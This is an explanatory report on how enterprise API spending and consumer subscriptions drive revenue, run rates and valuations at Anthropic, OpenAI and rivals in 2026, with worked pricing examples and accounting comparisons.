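# How enterprise spending and consumer subscriptions shape the valuations and pricing power of frontier AI companies

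## How AI companies sell access to their models

Frontier AI companies train models that are among the most capable available, and earn money by selling access to them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respectively. The models run in data centres, and customers use them over the internet. Businesses mostly pay according to how much they use the models, as they do for electricity. Individuals mostly pay a fixed monthly fee or nothing.

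The claim at issue is that business spending supports frontier AI companies' valuations more than individual subscriptions do, and that it also lets these companies keep their prices high.

### Tokens and the bill

A language model processes text in tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words. On current Claude models, a million tokens come to roughly 555,000 English words, according to *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs with updates to December 2026. On older Claude models, a million tokens held about 750,000 words. The number fell because newer models split the same text into approximately 30 percent more tokens, according to Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*. An unchanged price per token therefore buys less text than it used to.

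Suppose an analyst at an insurance firm wants a summary of a long research paper. The firm's software sends the paper and a question to Anthropic through the API, the interface through which a customer's programs send requests to a model. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of this kind holds about 125,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so processing the paper costs 50 cents. (The question adds a few dozen tokens, too few to matter.)

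The model then generates, say, 4,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning and a 1,000-token summary. Adi (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, points out that Anthropic bills the reasoning, or "thinking," tokens at the output rate, which is $20 per million for Opus 5.5. The 5,000 output tokens therefore cost 10 cents, and the whole request costs 60 cents. Anthropic returns the token counts with the answer and charges for the month's total.

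A second question about the same paper can cost much less, about 12.5 cents. The firm can pay Anthropic a 25% surcharge on the input price to store the processed paper for five minutes, and then pays a twentieth of the normal Opus 5.5 input price to reuse it in each later request. Anthropic also halves the price for customers who can wait for their results, and on some models doubles it for those who want faster output.

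These sums are trivial for one person asking one question, but they add up when a firm uses agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, repeatedly calling itself and other software, and every step consumes tokens. Spending can therefore grow with the number and length of the tasks a firm delegates, even if its headcount stays the same, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. In an example from Anthropic, an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens on Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running the session. A firm might run thousands of these sessions in a day.

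### List prices at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares Anthropic's current range with OpenAI's. The prices for the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Those for Terra and Luna come from OpenAI's published rate card for large customers who pay by the token under their ChatGPT contracts. The last column shows what the analyst's request would cost on each model, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

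| Model | Input, per million tokens | Stored input, per million | Output, per million | The analyst's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | $0.075 |
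| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.015 |

The two companies charge the same prices at the top, at $2 for input and $10 for output, and at the bottom for short prompts. Output costs five times as much as input on every model in the table. Within each company, the most expensive model costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, so a customer's choice of model can affect the bill more than its choice of supplier.

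Two models with the same price per token can still cost different amounts for the same job, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and models differ in how much they reason before answering. OpenAI warns its business customers that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens used, and therefore the total cost. The last column is a rough guide for comparing models across companies and is more reliable for comparing Anthropic's models with each other.

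### Plans, seats and negotiated contracts

Anthropic sells individuals access to the Claude app through a monthly subscription with usage limits, rather than charging per token. It sells organisations seats, which are accounts for named employees. The dollar prices below come from IntuitionLabs, and the limits for individual plans come from Anthropic.

| Claude plan | Price per month | Usage |
|---|---|---|
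| Free | $0 | Limited; no Opus or Fable models |
| Pro | $20, or $200 a year | The standard allowance, with a five-hour and a weekly limit |
| Max | $100 | Five times Pro's allowance |
| Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly allowance; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 if billed annually | More than Pro |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 if billed annually | Five times a standard seat |
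| Enterprise, self-service | $20 a seat, billed annually, at least 20 seats | All use billed at API rates |
| Enterprise, through sales staff | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Anthropic now sells its $200 tier as Ultra, though Sacra still lists it as a version of Max. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus also costs $20. ChatGPT subscribers likewise get the strongest models with a usage cap instead of a per-token charge. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, described weekly or monthly message caps for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's higher plans.

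A flat fee moves risk from the customer to the company. At API prices, $20 would pay for 33 of the analyst's requests. A Pro subscriber who sends fewer pays more than they would through the API, and one who sends more gets a discount, which the company contains by limiting usage.

The self-service Enterprise plan shifts the risk back to the customer. A hypothetical firm with 200 seats would pay $4,000 a month in seat fees. If each employee sent ten of the 60-cent requests on each of 21 working days, the firm would owe another $25,200 for usage. In this example, the seat fees cover access, and usage charges bring in most of the revenue.

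Larger customers negotiate their prices. Anthropic sets volume discounts case by case, and its sales-assisted plan includes incentives that depend on how much a customer commits to spend. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has tried to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. Much of its revenue still comes from customers who have made no such commitment and can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. On its token-based business contracts, OpenAI now charges for chat by the token instead of by the message.

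### Resale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A business can also buy access to Claude from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. This is often easier for a large firm, because it already has a contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can pay for the model on the same bill.

The company that runs the service varies by offering. On Amazon Bedrock and one of two versions offered through Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the service and invoices the customer. On Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic counts the tokens, converts the charge into units worth one cent each, and reports them hourly to the cloud provider's marketplace, which bills the customer monthly. The analyst's request would appear as 60 units.

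Buying through a reseller doesn't have to cost more. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists Amazon's global rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as OpenAI's own list price. The reseller takes a cut of the sale, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* described in February 2026. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so they profit from its growth both as shareholders and through their cut of sales.

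### Enterprise, API and usage-based revenue

The categories "enterprise", "API" and "usage-based" overlap because the first describes the customer, the second the sales channel and the third the method of charging. A student who builds an app with an API key pays by usage but is not an enterprise, while a law firm with 30 Team seats is a business customer that pays by subscription.

Some individual plans combine a flat fee with metered use. Anthropic, for example, lets Pro subscribers buy credits to use its Fable models. Since October 2026 it has also included monthly API credits in its Max, Ultra and Team plans. For Max those credits are worth $100, the full price of the plan.

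The available figures often divide revenue by how customers pay, while commentators discuss business spending, which depends on who the customers are. Anthropic splits its revenue into metered usage and subscriptions. Kahn describes the metered part, roughly 80% of the total in the first half of 2026, as coming from enterprise customers. That is probably close to the truth, but it counts a student who pays for metered usage as an enterprise and leaves out a law firm that buys subscriptions.

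### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is what a company records under accounting rules for a period that has ended. A firm that pays $240 in January for a year's Team seat adds $20 to Anthropic's revenue in each month of that year. Run rate, or annualised revenue, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Fast-growing companies like to quote it because last year's revenue badly understates their current size.

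Recognised revenue and run rate can differ widely. Anthropic recognised $16.956 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from the documents Anthropic filed before its planned sale of shares to the public. Four such quarters would total $67.8 billion, but Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October.

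Most of the gap of about $12 billion could come from timing. Third-quarter revenue covers July to September, so annualising it gives the run rate around the middle of August. A run rate for the end of October reflects sales about two months later. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or close to 14% a month. Two more months at that pace would have brought the annualised figure to about $88 billion. If Sacra's $80 billion is right, growth since the summer has been nearer 9% a month, which fits the slowdown that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But the $80 billion is an outside estimate, and Anthropic left its own figure for 31 October blank in the version it filed on 2 November.

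The method of calculation matters too. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who learned Anthropic's formula from an unnamed person familiar with the matter:

run rate = 13 × (usage-based sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, or about a year. The formula assumes that every recent sale will recur, which is a reasonable first guess for subscriptions but can mislead for metered use. A customer that spends $10 million on a single large job within the 28 days adds $130 million to the run rate, even if it never runs another. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Lauricella interviewed Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, who called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At best, run rate measures how repeatable that revenue is.

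### Gross and net reporting

Resale raises another accounting question. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace. The cloud provider keeps $20 as its cut, and the computing needed to answer the customer's requests costs Anthropic $40. (All three numbers are invented.)

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's cut, as an expense | $20 | none |
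| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $40 | $40 |
| Left over, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

Anthropic keeps the same $40 under gross and net reporting, but gross reporting makes it look like a larger business with thinner margins. Accountants choose between the methods by asking whether the company is the principal, which sells the service itself, or an agent, which arranges a sale for someone else. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group wrote in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that this choice would decide whether Anthropic's official revenue resembled the run rates it had announced. Anthropic reports its cloud-marketplace sales gross (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*), so its revenue includes the share that the marketplaces keep.

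## Who pays: the revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals

Large business customers supply about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and businesses of all sizes supply a little over half of OpenAI's. The evidence for Anthropic is much better because it has filed accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, as companies must before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with results up to the end of September, on 2 November. The 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo notes, but investors can sue over false statements in these documents, so Anthropic has a strong reason to get them right.

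OpenAI is still private. Its figures come from executives' remarks and press reports that cite unnamed people, so they are rounder and sometimes contradict each other.

### Anthropic's metered and subscription revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. According to Sacra, $26.3 billion of this (79%) came from metered usage and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions.

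The split between metered usage and subscriptions in Anthropic's revenue barely changed during the year. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage made up 80% of revenue in the first half, which leaves about $3.3 billion for subscriptions. Subtracting that from the nine-month subscription figure leaves about $3.6 billion for the third quarter alone, more than in the previous six months together. Subscriptions have therefore grown about as fast as metered usage.

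### Large accounts and small ones

Anthropic also divides its customers by how much they spent over the twelve months to 30 September.

| Spending over twelve months | Customers | Revenue | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | More than 11,900 | $26.1 billion | 74% | About $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | About $9.2 billion | 26% | About $230 |

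The first row, the number of smaller customers and their share come from the filing, as reported by Sacra. The other figures are calculated. Anthropic earned about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which brings the twelve-month total to $35.3 billion, and $26.1 billion is 74% of that. An average large customer brings in as much revenue as roughly 9,600 average small ones.

More than 1,900 of the large accounts spent over $1 million, and about 250 of those spent over $10 million. The other 10,000 or so spent between $100,000 and $1 million each, so together they supplied at most $10 billion. The accounts that spent over $1 million must therefore have supplied at least $16 billion, or about 46% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Without them, the average large account would be worth at most $1.5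 million.

Few of the large accounts are well-known companies. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). That is about 250 companies, or 2% of the accounts of this size. Most of the rest must be smaller American organisations or foreign ones.

Most of these accounts are also new. Anthropic had more than twelve times as many $100,000 customers in September 2026 as a year earlier, so it had fewer than 1,000 in September 2025. The number of customers above $1 million has grown even faster. Anthropic (2026) reported more than 500 in a February funding announcement, up from a dozen two years before. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Lauricella that there were more than 1,000 in April.

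The February and April counts used annualised spending, so a customer could qualify with one busy month. The September count of 1,900 used actual revenue over a full year, which is a harder test for customers that have recently begun to spend heavily. Growth since February has therefore probably been greater than the rise from 500 to 1,900.

### Who the 40 million small customers are

Most of the 40 million customers must be individuals. Ben Bajarin, an analyst Fried quotes, counts about 300 million businesses outside China. If all 40 million were businesses, Anthropic would already be selling to the equivalent of more than one in eight of them.

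The average of $230 a year is also close to the $200 annual price of Claude Pro, but the 40 million can't all have subscribed to Pro for the full year, because they would have paid at least $8 billion. If subscriptions made up about a fifth of revenue in late 2025, as they did later, Anthropic's subscription revenue over the twelve months was only about $7.3 billion, including business seats and the $100 and $200 monthly plans. Many of the 40 million probably subscribed for part of the year or paid for small amounts of metered use.

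In Anthropic's accounts, an insurer with a negotiated contract is a customer, and so, it seems, is someone who paid $20 in August and then cancelled. The number of customers is therefore a much poorer guide to where the money comes from than the revenue from each group.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumers

The split between metered and subscription revenue doesn't show how much consumers spend, because businesses also buy subscriptions and some individuals pay by usage. Business subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had quadrupled by the February announcement.

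The breakdown by customer size gives a firmer limit on consumers' share of Anthropic's revenue. Customers who spend less than $100,000 a year supply 26% of revenue. Very few individuals spend $100,000 a year on AI, so consumers can't supply much more than 26%. Their true share is lower, because the group also includes small firms. If businesses bought a third of Anthropic's subscriptions by value (a hypothetical figure) and individuals spent almost nothing on metered use, consumers would supply about 14% of revenue.

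Rolfes put the enterprise share at roughly 80%, which would fit if large accounts supplied 74% and smaller firms about 6%. But he may have counted metered usage as enterprise revenue, as Kahn did, so his figure may not be independent evidence.

Some of Anthropic's business revenue comes indirectly from consumers. A software company can build Claude into its own product, pay Anthropic by the token, and charge its users a monthly fee. If a hobbyist pays $20 for a coding app and the app's maker spends $12 of it on Claude, Anthropic records $12 of metered revenue from a business, but that revenue still depends on whether the hobbyist renews. There is no public figure for how much of Anthropic's revenue comes this way.

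Ordinary office work brings in less per person than the averages might suggest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users of Claude's Enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. A firm with 1,000 such users would spend under $900,000 a year, and would need more than 2,400 to reach the average large account's $2.2 million. Firms with fewer employees can spend that much only through heavier uses, such as coding or software that calls the model automatically.

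Anthropic may also have to turn away some paying customers. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions to train another model on the answers. If Anthropic fully enforced its rules, it would lose the metered revenue from all customers who break them.

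### OpenAI's shift towards business customers

At the start of 2026, consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and businesses about 40%, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. She had expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year, but on 14 August she told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue. CNBC reported her remarks, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

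Reports disagree on how fast OpenAI's business and consumer revenue grew in July. 凤凰网 gives monthly growth of 32% for business revenue and 20% for consumer revenue. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, which also cites CNBC, gives the same figure for business but gives 20% as the growth in OpenAI's total revenue. If that is right, and businesses supplied about 45% of revenue in June, consumer revenue grew by only about 10%. Business revenue grew faster than consumer revenue in both versions.

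Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second quarter, and that over half came from businesses. Blake credits OpenAI's coding agents, its GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for office tasks. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, in *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), reports that business revenue doubled from the previous quarter.

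Second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If businesses still supplied 40% of it, as at the start of the year, their spending rose from about $2.7 billion to $5.3 billion, while consumer spending rose from $4.0 billion to $4.7 billion. By this rough estimate, businesses accounted for four fifths of the increase.

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the third quarter than during all of 2025. Business revenue therefore overtook consumer revenue while consumer revenue was still growing, which is stronger evidence of business demand than if consumers had been leaving.

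### How OpenAI's run rate went from $70 billion to $50 billion

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion in February, according to The Information (2026), and had passed $40 billion by mid-August. On 29 September, Mills reported that it was close to $70 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been about $65 billion in July, so OpenAI appeared to have nearly caught up.

Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The difference came from accounting methods, not lost sales. Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, whereas OpenAI reports certain partner sales net, and US accounting rules allow both. The higher figure came from information shared with investors, who had wanted OpenAI's revenue calculated by Anthropic's method. Someone had therefore added the partners' share back in, and the press then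 reported the result as OpenAI's ordinary run rate.

Only the lower figure, $50 billion, fits OpenAI's recognised revenue. According to Mills's first report, the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. If that growth also applies to the $50 billion figure, the run rate was about $29 billion at the start of July. A steady climb from there to $50 billion averages about $40 billion a year, which produces $10 billion of revenue in three months, the amount OpenAI reported. A climb from $41 billion to $70 billion would have produced about $14 billion.

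The size of the gap also suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a large part of what they collect. Business revenue, counted OpenAI's way, was running at about $26 billion a year at the end of September. Even if all of it had come through partners, customers would have paid them $46 billion, and the partners would have kept $20 billion, or 43%. Some business revenue comes to OpenAI directly, so the partners' share must be higher.

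That is far more than a normal sales commission. A likely reason is that cloud providers that run the model themselves pay for the computing out of their share. The estimate assumes that partner sales explain the whole $20 billion, but Blake attributes the revision only partly to accounting, so the partners may keep somewhat less.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
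| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Share from businesses | At least 74%, over twelve months | Just over half, in the third quarter |
| Sales through cloud partners | Full price counted | For certain partners, only OpenAI's share counted |
| Latest run rate | $80 billion at the end of October (Sacra's estimate) | About $50 billion at the end of November (press reports) |

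The revenue figures in the table are not directly comparable, but Anthropic is ahead under any plausible adjustment. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. If the same was true in the third quarter, those sales came to about $8.5 billion. If the cloud providers kept 40% of that, Anthropic's revenue would be about $13.6 billion under OpenAI's method, which excludes their share. They would have to keep more than 80% for Anthropic's revenue to fall to OpenAI's $10 billion.

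The accounting affects the business share more. Partners sell mostly to businesses, so leaving out their portion makes OpenAI look more dependent on consumers than its customers' spending suggests. At the end of September, businesses made up roughly $26 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. If the $20 billion left out for partners also came from businesses, they were spending about $46 billion out of $70 billion, or nearly two thirds.

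On that basis, OpenAI's sales to businesses are also much closer to Anthropic's. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to an estimated $80 billion in October. If large accounts made up 74% of it, as they did over the previous twelve months, they were spending $48 billion to $59 billion a year. OpenAI's $46 billion is slightly below that range. The headline figures of $50 billion for OpenAI and $80 billion for Anthropic make the gap look wider because Anthropic counts everything its customers spend, while OpenAI leaves out $20 billion.

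The full price is better for measuring demand because it shows how much customers are willing to spend on a company's models. The net figure is closer to what the company has available to pay its own costs. An investor who divides a valuation by revenue gets a lower multiple when using the full price.

### OpenAI's growth stalls in October and November

OpenAI's growth stopped soon after the restatement. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December cited in *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (东方财富网, 2026). This was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the fourth quarter, which implies a forecast of about $62 billion.

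Consumers and businesses each spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). The Journal's sources mainly blamed a weak reception for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2.

A disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 is unlikely to fully explain why OpenAI's revenue stalled. Revenue had been flat since about the end of September, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. A disappointing launch could explain why growth didn't resume in the last two weeks of November, but something else must have stopped it in October.

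A billing mistake reduced sales a little further. OpenAI undercharged most users for GPT-6.2 when it launched, so subscribers could do more work before reaching their limits and had less reason to buy extra credits. Tibo Sottiaux, an OpenAI employee, announced the correction on 25 November and told subscribers they would now reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra model and 25% faster on Sol. The error lasted about a week, so it can't account for much of a two-month stall either.

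Competition is a more likely cause. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a given task. Anthropic's estimated run rate was still rising in October while OpenAI's was flat, as one would expect if some customers were moving work to Claude. But we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether the same customers were involved.

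Accounting may also explain part of the slowdown. If some of OpenAI's business customers began buying through cloud partners instead of directly, OpenAI would record less revenue from them even if they spent the same amount. Its net run rate could then stay flat while customers' total spending grew. But reports of weaker spending by both groups suggest most of the slowdown was real.

The stall weakens the idea that business customers provide more dependable income than consumers. In August, Friar could point to business revenue that had grown 32% in a month. By November, both the business and consumer sides of the company were missing their targets.

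### Google and the open-weight developers

Google's AI revenue is harder to divide between businesses and consumers. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, its Workspace office software, Android phones and the Chrome browser. A firm that subscribes to Workspace pays one fee for email, documents and Gemini. People pay nothing for Gemini's answers in Google search, and Google earns money from the advertisements on the page.

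Any figure for Gemini's business revenue would depend on how much of the Workspace fee one assigned to AI. Suppose a firm pays a hypothetical $20 a month for each employee's account. Assigning $10 of that to Gemini produces five times as much revenue as assigning $2, and neither choice is obviously wrong. The number of users doesn't determine the right share. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra, but that count includes people who pay nothing.

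Google also receives some of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, through its cut of Claude sales and the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, may have many business users but earn little from them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The American company Fireworks runs Kimi K3 on its own service, so American businesses can pay Fireworks instead of Moonshot to use it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Moonshot's sales are therefore a poor guide to how much businesses use its models.

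## Why business accounts grow

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, which Rijo gives as $1.382 billion. New customers explain part of the rise. But probably more than half of it came from businesses that were already paying in 2025 and now pay far more. A bill can grow this fast because it is the product of four numbers:

spending = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

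Suppose a firm triples the number of employees who use Claude, each delegates twice as many tasks, and each task uses twice as many tokens. Even if the price per token falls by a quarter, the bill is nine times as high (3 × 2 × 2 × 0.75). An individual on a flat monthly plan would pay the same fee as before.

### Users, tasks, tokens and prices

The number of users grew as Anthropic released agents for more kinds of work. It released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude Cowork, which does office tasks such as moving data between applications, followed in January 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Some employers add many users at once. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra, though many of them may rarely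 open it.

It is harder to tell how many more tasks each person delegates. Anthropic (2025) reported that use of Claude Code had grown more than tenfold in three months, but that figure mixes new users with existing users who delegated more or longer tasks. Users can now also schedule recurring tasks, which run without anyone asking for each one.

Tokens per task have both risen and fallen. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Lauricella that customers were running more agents through more steps and using more tokens on each task. But newer models can use fewer tokens for the same task. Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The list price fell by only 20%, from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $25 to $20 for output. The rest of the saving probably came from using about a quarter fewer tokens (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), unless Anthropic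 also cut the price of stored input by more than 20%.

Falling prices have so far cost Anthropic little compared with what it has gained from growth in usage. According to Sacra, the company estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

Lower prices may even increase total spending, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Rolfes's example is Vercel, which helps developers build websites and gives them access to AI models. In its July 2026 data, the average price per token was down 13.6% and the number of tokens was up 59%, so spending rose 37%. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, also cites Anthropic, whose quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut its Opus prices in November 2025.

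Neither case proves that the lower price caused the extra spending. Anthropic's price cut came with a better model, Opus 4.5, and usage was already growing quickly. Vercel's customers might have bought nearly as many tokens at the old price, in which case the cut only reduced the model suppliers' revenue.

### One job by a coding agent

Suppose a developer at an insurance firm asks Claude Code to fix a bug that miscalculates refunds. The agent reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the firm's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

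Each step is a separate request to the model, which keeps no memory between requests, so the software resends all the instructions, files, earlier edits and test results each time. A few dozen short steps can consume millions of tokens this way.

The table shows what the job costs on Opus 5.5, using invented token counts and Anthropic's actual prices. New input costs $5 per million tokens, including the 25% surcharge for storing it, and stored input costs $0.20 per million.

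| Stage | Requests | New input tokens | Stored input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 10 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | $0.46 |
| Editing | 10 | 10,000 | 650,000 | 10,000 | $0.38 |
| Testing | 5 | 10,000 | 375,000 | 2,000 | $0.17 |
| Retrying after a failed test | 15 | 20,000 | 1,350,000 | 13,000 | $0.63 |
| Total | 40 | 100,000 | 2,675,000 | 30,000 | $1.64 |

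Stored input makes up 95% of the tokens but only a third of the cost. If the firm paid the full input price for it every time, the job would cost $11.70.

Retrying is the most expensive stage, and each further attempt costs more than the last because the record keeps getting longer. Another failed test would add about 69 cents. (A ten-minute break before the retry would add roughly 40 cents, because the stored record would have expired.)

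### From one job to a team

If the insurer's 50 developers each delegate ten of these jobs a day, 21 working days a month, the firm pays about $17,200 a month, or $206,000 a year. That's enough to put a fairly small team among Anthropic's large accounts.

The cost per developer is about $343 a month, or $16 per working day. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous collection of estimates from spring 2026, gives a similar figure of $13 per active day, which is weak evidence that the example is plausible. The top 5% of users on Claude's Enterprise plan spend much more, about $1,500 a month, according to Armstrong.

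Suppose a developer costs the firm $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, or about $100 an hour. At $343 a month, the agent costs 2% as much as the developer and pays for itself if it saves the developer three and a half hours a month. At $1,500 a month, it costs 9% as much and has to save 15 hours. Time the developer spends checking the agent's work counts against the saving.

A manager can easily justify letting usage grow when the break-even point is this low. But the hours saved don't reduce the firm's costs unless it employs fewer developers than it otherwise would. If the developers use the time to build more software, the firm pays the same salaries plus the AI bill, and profits only if the extra software is worth more than that bill.

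### How much of the demand is for coding

Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million in September 2025. According to Futurum Group, it had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, when Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion. Claude Code's share was therefore about 18%. *Private Company Research Note* puts the share at only 8% for April, but it appears to divide Claude Code's February revenue by Anthropic's April total of $30 billion, so its estimate is too low.

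Coding's true share is higher than 18%, because that figure leaves out coding tools that other companies build on Claude and pay for through the API. Armstrong thinks Anthropic is, for now, mostly a Claude Code business.

On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, 5% of a firm's users can account for more than half of its bill. Suppose the top 50 of a firm's 1,000 users spend $1,500 each a month, for a total of $75,000. If the other 950 don't write code and spend $75 each, the upper limit of Anthropic's average for such users, they add about $71,000.

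Coding suits agents partly because software is easy to test. An agent can run the program, find out that it failed, and use more tokens on another attempt. It can't check a marketing plan in the same way.

Demand for software can also grow when it becomes cheaper to write. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, argues that companies may respond by building more of it, whereas processing insurance claims or reviewing contracts faster may leave less work to do. An insurer doesn't receive more claims because an AI agent handles them quickly. Lorica also warns that developers have been unusually keen to use AI, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how much lawyers or accountants will spend.

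His argument is plausible. An insurer, for example, might use cheaper labour to examine every claim for fraud instead of a sample. But the argument doesn't settle how much revenue office work will bring in. So far, the average of less than $75 a month shows that most office workers on the Enterprise plan have found far less for agents to do than developers have.

### Net revenue retention of 900%

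Net revenue retention measures how much existing customers' spending has changed:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers spend now ÷ what they spent then

Suppose a company had three customers a year ago, who spent $10,000, $60,000 and $30,000. The first now spends $400,000, the second spends $500,000, and the third has left. Their total spending has risen from $100,000 to $900,000, so retention is 900%, even though the company lost a third of its customers. Retention excludes revenue from customers who joined during the year.

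Anthropic reported retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026. Armstrong puts the median for public software companies at 110% and the previous record at 189%, which the data company Snowflake reached when its quarterly product revenue was about $69 million. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140% to 170%.

Anthropic's measure isn't strictly comparable with the others. It excludes Pro and Max subscribers and includes only what the company calls "qualified customers". These exclusions probably raise the result, because they remove many people who pay a fixed fee or cancel after a month.

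The figure still implies that existing accounts produced most of the company's growth. If qualified customers supplied three quarters of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, they spent about $1.04 billion then and $9.3 billion a year later. That increase would account for 53% of the company's revenue growth, or 71% if they had supplied all of the revenue in the 2025 quarter.

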